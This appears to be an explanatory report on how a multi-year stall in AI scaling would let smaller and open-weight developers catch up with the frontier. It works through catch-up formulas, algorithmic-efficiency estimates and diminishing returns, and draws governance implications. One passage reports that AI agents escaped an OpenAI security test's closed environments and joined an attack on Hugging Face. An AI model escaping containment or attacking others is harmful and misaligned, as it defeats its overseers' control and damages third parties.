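# How a long stall in AI scaling would spread frontier capability, and what that would do to governance

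## What would a stall in AI scaling be, and why might it spread the technology?

A stall in AI scaling is a period of years in which the best AI systems stop improving, or in which the spending that drives their improvement stops rising. None had happened by December 2026. The possibility matters for policy because an AI system of any given quality gets cheaper to build over time, and that cost would probably keep falling during a stall. Smaller companies, governments and groups that give their models away could then build systems as good as those that only a few rich companies had built before. If a dangerous kind of AI became possible some years later, many developers would be able to build it.

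### How developers build and run AI models

General-purpose AI models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Each is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units connect. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model, often by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to plan a trip or fix a program.

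Training and running an AI model both use computing power, or "compute". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the model afterwards. It has become more important with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps and do better when they can take more steps.

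Scaling means improving models by training larger ones on more data with more compute. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) notes that capability has risen predictably with these inputs for six years. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Part of that growth comes from better hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and most of the rest comes from higher spending. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, has also improved two- to sixfold a year, according to a 2024 estimate used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of roughly 10 to 30 times a year.

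The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. Few companies can afford to work at the frontier. In early 2026 the computing for one frontier training run cost about $500 million, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. Everyone behind the frontier is a follower, including smaller firms, state programmes and open-weight developers. The diffusion lag is the time a given class of followers takes to match a capability after a leader first has it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that this lag is often under a year for open-weight developers.

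An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring them. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and customers send requests over the internet. Followers can still learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward because it needs an existing model to imitate, but this limit hardly matters to a follower who only wants to catch up during a stall.

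### Four kinds of stall

In a spending stall, leading AI companies stop increasing their training budgets, but hardware and algorithms keep improving for everyone. Disappointing revenue is a plausible cause. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and if the returns are poor they may cut spending sharply, leaving progress to depend more on better algorithms. Physical limits look further off. According to forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 before energy, chips or data limited it. Construction time might slow growth sooner. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, offers a best guess that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of lead time. That would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.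 The delay would be a slowdown rather than a stall, and it applies to a company's total stock of chips more than to the size of any one training run.

The frontier can still advance slowly when spending stalls, because leaders also get better chips and algorithms. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz worked through a simple model in which every developer's spending stays constant. More and more developers reach each capability, but the biggest spenders stay ahead because the same falling costs let them advance further. Followers catch up only if they raise their own budgets or if additional compute stops improving capabilities much.

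Under a capability ceiling, current methods would no longer yield better systems, however much anyone spent on compute. The cause could be diminishing returns to larger training runs or a shortage of data. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a projection in which developers use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts a plateau among its plausible scenarios for 2030 and compares it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) notes that planes have still become far more fuel-efficient, safer and cheaper since the 1960s. One narrow AI task has already reached a similar plateau. Heim and Pilz point out that programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which leaves a richer developer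 almost no room to improve on them.

A stall might affect only some of what models do. Training by reward has produced large gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI systems, published tests in November 2026 in which models had to design new evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of those evaluations useful. If progress stopped first on tasks that are hard to check, followers could catch up in research judgement while the leaders continued to extend their lead in mathematics.

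A full stall is one in which capability, spending and efficiency all stop improving. It would take several failures at once, such as a collapse in investment and an end to progress in chips and algorithms, and it seems the least likely of the four. It would also spread the technology least, because a follower training from scratch would have to spend about as much as the leader did. The cheap routes would be distillation and using weights that leaders had published or failed to protect.

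The last kind is an agreed halt, in which leaders stop advancing because of a law or an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses one proposal, Plan A, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause, but chips would keep accumulating. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months, so the frozen frontier gets easier to reach the longer the pause lasts. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it broke the agreement on the first day, but less than six months if it broke it two years in. Gan takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, and derives the second figure from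 it and the assumed growth in compute.

### The position in December 2026

AI capability was still rising in December 2026, and at Anthropic it was rising faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the result as progress about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. In November 2024 the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a later, different set in the same series. Critics had said in 2022 that deep learning was reaching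 diminishing returns, and talk of a plateau returned in late 2024. Gusev and Bernal Neira find that models have overtaken every plateau predicted so far, though they allow that one could still come. In November 2026 a panel convened by Stanford University again concluded that scaling was hitting limits, as Constantin (2026) relates in *Stanford AI100 report*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that extrapolations from benchmarks predicted task lengths 33 times as long as those models could reliably finish inside OpenAI. The real task lengths were also growing, but more slowly, so Naam's figures count against the fastest forecasts and do not show a stall.

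### From a stall to a crowded field

The argument that a stall would spread the technology, and leave it harder to govern, has five steps.

1. The leaders stop, and the frontier stays where it is for years. This is the hypothesis.
2. The cost of reaching that frontier keeps falling. Past trends support this, but it needs evidence that they would survive a stall.
3. Followers arrive. This needs evidence about how far behind they are, and about obstacles other than cost.
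4. The field becomes crowded, with many developers near the frontier and small leads between them, where there had been a concentrated field of a few developers with large leads. Evidence is needed here as well, because a leader may keep advantages that have nothing to do with the quality of its best model, such as enough chips to run far more copies of it.
5. A new method appears, or a halt ends, and a dangerous advance becomes possible. It now starts from the crowded field. Whether that is worse depends on evidence that many level developers take less care than a few, or are harder to bind by rules.

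Costs would not necessarily keep falling during a stall. Cotra explains that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that each new gain in efficiency takes more work to find than the last. Until recently, growth in staff and compute made up for this. A spending stall would remove some of that growth, so algorithms might improve more slowly, and the argument that a stall would spread the technology depends on their continued improvement. AI systems that do research could fill the gap, as they seem to be doing at Anthropic.

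In Gan's model, a follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead even when the leader has stopped completely. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already worked out, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. This borrowing supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Catching up takes so long because there is less left to borrow as the gap narrows, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

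### Why a stall might not remove the danger

A stall would hold off the dangers that only a better system could bring, for as long as it lasted, but it would not prevent harm from what existing systems can already do. In July 2026, AI agents escaped the closed environments of an OpenAI security test and reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If the frontier had stopped advancing that month, followers would in time have had models capable of the same thing, some of them with weights that anyone could download. The volume of such activity could also grow during a stall. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that the price of a fixed capability has fallen every year and that running the same model with more computation produces more results.

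A moving frontier also gives some protection that a stall would remove. Heim and Pilz expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers who spend most and to reach others after a delay. During that delay, governments can prepare, and the leading developers can use their stronger models for defence, for example to find security holes before attackers exploit them with weaker models. Once followers have caught up with a stopped frontier, nobody has a stronger model to defend with. If a new method turns up, any of many developers might be the first to use it, and the others would already have most of what they needed to follow. A government that had learned to supervise a handful of companies would have to identify the other developers too.

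The best reply is that a stall gives safety research more time. In Gan's model, a year of such research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. The figure rests on an assumed scenario, but the effect is plausible and is a good reason to want a pause. This benefit would have to outweigh the risk from additional developers. It may also have to outweigh a growing difficulty in getting them to agree on anything, though people on AI safety forums dispute whether that difficulty would grow. The size of the risk from additional developers depends first on how quickly falling costs would bring followers to the frontier.

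## How do falling training costs let followers reach a frontier that has stopped?

Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Language models have also become cheaper to train. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how such falling costs spread capabilities, and gives in full the argument that Heim and Pilz later summarised.

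### The access effect and the performance effect

If a developer spends *i* dollars on training, the model's performance is *p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))*, where *f<sub>h</sub>* (hardware price-performance) converts dollars into operations and *f<sub>a</sub>* (algorithmic efficiency) converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, and Pilz and colleagues call their combination compute efficiency.

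As compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect moves the curve left and the performance effect moves it up.

The performance effect also helps leaders, so they normally stay ahead while capabilities spread. By the time a company with a moderate budget can train a model with a given capability, the largest investor already has a better one.

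A performance ceiling weakens the leaders' advantage because it dampens the performance effect but not the access effect. A leader at the ceiling gains almost nothing from better chips and algorithms, while the cost of reaching the ceiling keeps falling for everyone else. The ceiling can be technical, when a model has already learned everything relevant from its training data, although Pilz and colleagues know of this only from a simplified experiment. It can also be practical, as when a voice-controlled device responds to a fixed list of commands and so does not become more useful when its model gets better at recognizing rare words.

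Pilz and colleagues begin with three simplifying assumptions: each developer's budget stays constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and developers use only models they trained themselves. In reality, AI companies' investment in training grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, which widened the leaders' advantage. A stall in spending would make the first assumption more realistic, at least for the leaders.

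### The catch-up time

Suppose the leader's last training run cost *B* dollars, and the same result gets *G* times cheaper every year. After *t* years it costs *B/G<sup>t</sup>*. A follower with a budget of *B/r* can afford it once *G<sup>t</sup>* has reached *r*, which gives

*t = ln(r) / ln(G)*

The wait grows only logarithmically as the follower's budget shrinks, so each tenfold cut adds the same number of years.

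*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. The algorithmic rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analysed 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Multiplying the two rates gives *G* = 3.92. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget catches up in 1.7 years, one with a hundredth in 3.4 years and one with a thousandth in 5.1 years. If the frontier run cost $500 million, these followers would have $50 million, $5 million and $500,000 to spend. With hardware gains alone, they would need 6.8, 13.7 and 20.5 years.

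Followers can shorten the wait by spending more. If a follower's budget grows by a factor *h* each year, *G* in the formula becomes *G × h*. Doubling the budget every year would cut the wait from 3.4 years to 2.2.

The formula covers only the final training run. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), AI companies often use much of their compute for experiments. A follower that had to rediscover a leader's secret methods would also have to pay for some of those experiments. The result is therefore best read as the date when a follower can afford the final run, though other obstacles may hold it back for longer.

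### Catch-up times at newer rates

Hardware has recently improved a little faster than 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). It grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Followers would probably catch up in similar jumps, since most of the gain arrives with new generations of chips.

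Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. That figure also covers post-training, which the 2.8-fold estimate leaves out. The uncertainty is wide because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon reach the top of any benchmark, which leaves few to compare over long periods. Some developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

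*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an even higher estimate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. It therefore measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the rate that matters to a follower. The estimated reduction is 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the trends are averaged. For the following year, the post's overall forecast was a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

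Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates a much lower rate, about 2.5-fold a year. It pools three estimates for training with one for inference, and the inference estimate is only indirect evidence about training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold a year for inference, using the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

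The table shows what these rates imply for followers whose budgets do not change. The first two rows repeat the worked example. The third uses Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, and the fourth uses Tadepalli's figure.

| Yearly gain in hardware | Yearly gain in algorithms | Years to catch up with 1/10 of the budget | With 1/100 | With 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
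| 1.4 | none | 6.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 1.49 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 1.49 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 1.49 | none | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 1.33 (memory prices normalise) | none | 8.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| 1.11 (memory shortage) | none | 21.9 | 43.7 | 65.6 |

The last two rows come from a scenario in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). Matsuoka reports that contract prices for conventional memory chips rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that memory now makes up 40–50% of the cost of an AI chip's components. New factories will not add much supply until 2027 or 2028, and the head of one large manufacturer has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. In Matsuoka's base case, the cost of each operation falls 25% a year, but if the shortage persists, it falls only 10%. Epoch AI's 49% comes from chips sold up to the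 end of 2025, before most of this price rise, so it may be too optimistic for the next few years.

The shortage's effect on followers depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they kept improving 2.5-fold a year, a persistent shortage would lengthen the wait for a follower with a hundredth of the budget from 3.5 years to 4.5. If they stopped improving and the shortage persisted, the same follower would wait more than four decades. A spending stall might end the shortage, because memory makers have moved most of their production towards AI and server chips, and lower demand from AI companies would free some of it. The shortage is more likely to slow followers under a capability ceiling, because companies might keep buying chips to run existing models.

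### What each kind of stall does to the gap

The formula applies directly under a capability ceiling, because the leader's capability stays fixed while the cost of matching it falls. Followers catch up in order of budget, largest first. At the rates in the worked example, developers with a tenth of the leader's budget catch up after 1.7 years, and each further tenfold drop in budget adds another 1.7 years. Any developer that waits long enough fully matches the capability of the leader's best models.

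If spending stalls, the ratio between budgets stays fixed, but the leader can keep advancing through better chips and algorithms. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level after 3.4 years, but by then the leader has gained 3.4 years of improvements, so the follower remains 3.4 years behind unless it spends more. If it doubled its budget every year while the leader's stayed flat, it would match the leader's spending in 6.6 years. How much a constant lag matters in practice depends partly on whether additional compute brings diminishing returns.

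A spending stall still helps followers, because it stops the lag from growing. In the source for the worked example, leaders' budgets grow about 3.57-fold a year. At that pace, each year of growth adds about 0.93 years to the lag of a follower with a fixed budget. Measured in time, such a follower makes almost no headway until the leaders stop raising their budgets.

In a full stall *G* equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so followers gain nothing by waiting and can catch up only by spending more or copying. Copying could still be cheap. Matsuoka expects the cost of reproducing the previous frontier by distillation and further training of open-weight models to fall towards $5 million by 2030, compared with $18 billion to $38 billion for a new frontier model. Some of that fall depends on training recipes improving and developers releasing stronger open models, both of which would stop in a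 full stall.

An agreed halt looks much like a capability ceiling to followers outside the agreement, but the leaders could resume scaling as soon as it ended. If chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates in the worked example, a leader with an unchanged budget could train its next model after a five-year halt with about 930 times the effective compute of its last. Followers would have caught up with the leaders' old models but not with what the leaders could then build.

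Algorithmic progress also makes a halt harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers rules that ban training runs above a set number of operations, and cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. To keep banning the same capability, regulators would have to cut the limit 9-fold over two years at the slow rate and 3,600-fold at the fast rate. Eventually developers could train a dangerous model on a small cluster of chips that no inspector monitors. Cheaper hardware doesn't change the limit needed, but it lets more developers afford a run of any given size.

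### Would algorithms keep improving after leaders stopped scaling?

All the short catch-up times depend on algorithms continuing to improve during a stall. Past improvements came while leaders were rapidly increasing their training compute, and some may have depended on that growth.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various innovations. Most innovations saved a modest proportion of compute, which was about the same at every scale. Switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, the type used in today's language models, saved more as performance rose. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs at a low level of performance and 29 times less at a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and estimated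 that algorithms had become about 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms, and the benefits of both grow with scale. For a developer limited to 10<sup>16</sup> operations, they estimated that a decade of algorithmic progress improved efficiency about 20-fold, less than hardware did.

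A leader's current training cost already includes the benefit of Transformers. During a stall, a follower gets that benefit as its compute approaches the leader's, but it needs new inventions to match the leader with less compute. Innovations that worked equally well at every scale improved training efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. If algorithms improved only that fast during a stall, and hardware improved 1.49-fold a year, catching up would take 4.7 years with a tenth of the leader's budget, 9.5 years with a hundredth and 14.2 years with a thousandth.

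Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms don't increase a developer's capability until it gets more compute. If *A* already exceeded the leader's *T* when the leader stopped scaling, a follower would need as many operations as the leader had used, and could catch up only by waiting for cheaper hardware. The waits would then be the 5.8, 11.5 and 17.3 years in the table.

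There are good reasons to doubt that followers are this badly off. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, and their result for 2023 extrapolates a trend far beyond that size. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 8-month figure, also looked for innovations whose benefits grow with scale and found their effect negligible in its data.

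More direct evidence is that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues report. None of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Gains found on small models can also carry over to larger ones. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied public contests to train a model as quickly as possible and found that most of the progress in the medium-sized contest came from scaling up ideas from the small one. The models in both contests are tiny next to a frontier model, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that better algorithms help only developers who keep scaling.

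MIRI's faster rates are also for reaching a fixed level of capability, but costs may not keep falling that fast all the way to the frontier. Some models trained cheaply from 2023 to 2025 may have learned from stronger ones, and a follower approaching a stopped frontier would run out of stronger models to learn from.

Progress would probably also slow if the number of researchers stopped growing, because each doubling of total research to date would take longer than the last. Tadepalli estimates that each such doubling makes algorithms about 2.1 times more efficient, and that research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. On these figures, and assuming that researchers do not duplicate one another's work, five years of research by a constant staff would make algorithms about 6 times more efficient, compared with about 100 times if the staff kept growing. With a constant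 staff and hardware improving 1.49-fold a year, the three followers would need about 2.6, 6.5 and 11 years to catch up.

AI systems that do research could make up for the missing researchers. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of cases with no growth in compute or staff. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability, and the simulations leave out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback from AI capability to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate the current gain at 9%, though it is rising. A capability ceiling would weaken this feedback further, because the AI systems doing the research would stop getting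 more capable. They could still become cheaper to run, so a company could use more of them.

Researchers might also change what they work on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that large training runs have benefited most from new methods because leading companies were scaling up and had little reason to look for methods that suited small runs. A long limit on compute would give them a reason, and any such methods they published would help followers most.

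Algorithms would therefore probably keep improving in a long stall, but more slowly. A five-year capability ceiling would give developers with a tenth of the leaders' budget enough time to catch up, even at either of the reduced rates above. Developers with a hundredth of the budget would catch up in that time only if algorithms kept improving at close to their past pace, or if the developers spent more or copied the leaders' models.

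## Do diminishing returns close the gap between large and small developers?

If leaders stop raising their budgets, a follower with a hundredth of their budget stays about 3.4 years behind them, at the growth rates in the worked example. That lag would matter less over time if each year of progress improved AI models by less than the year before. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach et al.), the source of those growth rates, argues that improvements do shrink in this way. It concludes that "meek" models, which are trained on small budgets, will eventually perform almost as well as the best.

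### How the gap in prediction error rises and falls

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gundlach and colleagues use a published scaling law for how loss falls as training compute *C* grows:

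*L(C) = 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7*

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The first term is avoidable loss, and halving it takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. One spends $1,000 on every later model, while the other, the leader, raises its budget about 3.6-fold a year (3.57 before rounding). Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by 3.92 a year, so the leader's grows 14-fold a year in all. With *C<sub>0</sub>* for the starting compute, the gap after *t* years is

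*1070 × (3.92<sup>t</sup> C<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.155</sup> − 1070 × (14<sup>t</sup> C<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.155</sup>*

| Years | Leader's budget | Loss with $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.119 | 1.917 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $338 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |

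In the first year, the leader removes 34% of its avoidable loss and the small developer removes only 19%, so a gap opens. But the leader soon has little left to remove. The gap peaks after 3.3 years, when both losses are falling by about 0.09 a year, and then narrows as the small developer's loss falls faster. By year ten, the leader spends 338,000 times as much as the small developer, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak.

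The peak comes where the gap's rate of change is zero:

*t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years*

The gap takes the same time to peak whether the smaller developer starts with $1,000 or $1 million. That time is counted from when the starting budget was last enough for a frontier model, which for $1,000 was 2017. Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems* puts the peak at roughly five years, but the paper's formula and growth rates give 3.3 years.

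The result is sensitive to the exponent. With an older scaling law's exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after 9.1 years, which the paper rounds to about ten. The larger exponent has better support. In their separate study of the sources of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues note that later researchers traced errors in the older law to its small models and to details of its parameter counting and training.

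A small gap in loss can still be easy to detect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap. As the models converge, it rises from 13 tokens when the gap peaks to 30 in year ten, which is still only a sentence or two. A real observer would need more.

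Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. The paper therefore converts it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and finds the same rise and fall in the leader's advantage. The advantage lasts longer when a task requires two or five correct answers in a row.

### What happens when spending stops growing

An appendix to *Meek Models* considers a leader whose investment stops growing after five years, for instance because energy or training data runs short. This changes the gap very little. In year ten, the leader's budget is still $581,000 instead of $338 million, yet the gap is 0.064 instead of 0.088. The extra money would have bought little because the leader had already removed most of its avoidable loss.

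Once the leader's budget is flat, the gap shrinks about 19% a year, halving every 3.3 years. That pace depends on algorithms continuing to improve 2.8-fold a year. The experiments on small models suggest a much slower rate of 9% a year. At that rate, and with hardware improving 1.49-fold a year, the gap would shrink about 7% a year and take nine years to halve.

The ratio between the two developers' avoidable losses stays constant during such a stall. A leader with 100 times the follower's budget always has about half as much avoidable loss. So whether the follower is catching up depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters, and the formula does not determine which one does.

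Data from real models don't settle the question either. Gundlach and colleagues lacked figures on training compute, so they used parameter count as a rough substitute, which is available only for open models. They compared the best scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with those of 7-billion-parameter models. The gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. Their model predicts that the gap will keep growing until about 2027, so a growing gap is not yet evidence against it. Models that cost a fixed amount to run did converge, but that doesn't show who can train them.

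### Measures with an upper limit and measures without one

The same three researchers returned to the problem in 2026 with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown. Their paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compares two hypothetical software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with tolerable reliability. Both prefer better models, but the first engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The length of the tasks that the second engineer can hand over has no such limit.

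Let *P(C)* be a measure of performance that is a smooth function of effective compute and never falls as compute grows. The leader and the follower both start with compute *C<sub>0</sub>*. After *t* years the leader has *b<sup>t</sup>C<sub>0</sub>* and the follower has *a<sup>t</sup>C<sub>0</sub>*, where *b > a > 1*. The paper calls the measure "meek" if the gap *P(b<sup>t</sup>C<sub>0</sub>) − P(a<sup>t</sup>C<sub>0</sub>)* tends to zero as *t* grows for every such pair of growth rates, and "mighty" if it does not.

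Every measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, is "meek", meaning that the gap between large and small developers must vanish as their compute grows without end. Both developers' scores approach the same limit. Loss is meek too, because it can't fall below its floor.

A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, meaning that *P(C) / log log C* tends to zero. (The proof also requires that the rate at which *P* changes with log log *C* eventually only rises or only falls.) The double logarithm is the threshold because the logarithms of the two developers' compute, *t* log *b* + log *C<sub>0</sub>* and *t* log *a* + log *C<sub>0</sub>*, approach a fixed ratio, which a second logarithm turns into a fixed difference. The gap therefore approaches a constant if the measure grows like log log *C*, and closes if it grows more slowly.

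Almost no useful measure grows that slowly. Going from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations raises log log *C* by only about 0.26. In practice, a measure converges if it has a ceiling and usually does not otherwise.

These theorems describe a continuing race, in which the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's. Followers do better in a spending stall because the ratio between the two stays fixed. The boundary between measures on which the gap closes and those on which it widens then moves from log log *C* to log *C*, under a similar condition on how steadily the measure grows. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the gap stays constant during a spending stall, whereas it would widen in a race. If a measure rises as a power of compute, the gap still grows without limit. Under a capability ceiling, followers can close the gap because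 every measure of a model's quality has an upper limit that they can reach.

### Success rates and task lengths

The researchers' main example uses a measure from METR, which times human experts on software tasks and finds the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. In the example, a leader that triples its spending each year follows this trend, while a follower whose budget has stayed the same since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. These figures are stylised and are not forecasts.

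| Date | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success | Leader's task length at 50% success | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 84% | 50% | 6.7 hours | 1 hour |
| January 2030 | 99% | 86% | 318 hours | 8 hours |
| March 2033 | over 99.9% | 97% | 14,300 hours | 67 hours |

The gap in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at 34 percentage points in late 2026 and is under 3 points by 2033. For the same two developers and under the same trend, the gap in the length of tasks they can complete grows over that period from about 6 hours to about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work.

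If the leader's budget had instead stopped growing in October 2026, while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, then five years later the leader would succeed on 99% of one-hour tasks and the follower on 94%. The leader could still complete tasks 6.7 times as long as the follower could (175 hours versus 26). If models had hit a capability ceiling in October 2026, the leader would have stayed at 6.7-hour tasks and the follower would have caught up after 2.9 years.

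Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how small differences in accuracy become large differences in task length. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, then the length it can complete with probability *s* is

*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

Two models that score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps can differ tenfold in the length of the tasks they can complete. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693.

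The formula assumes that errors are independent and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and found that accuracy fell as the task went on. Models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Larger models lasted for more steps but still had this weakness, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. The formula is too simple, but the tests support its main implication, that models with nearly perfect accuracy on one step can differ greatly on long tasks.

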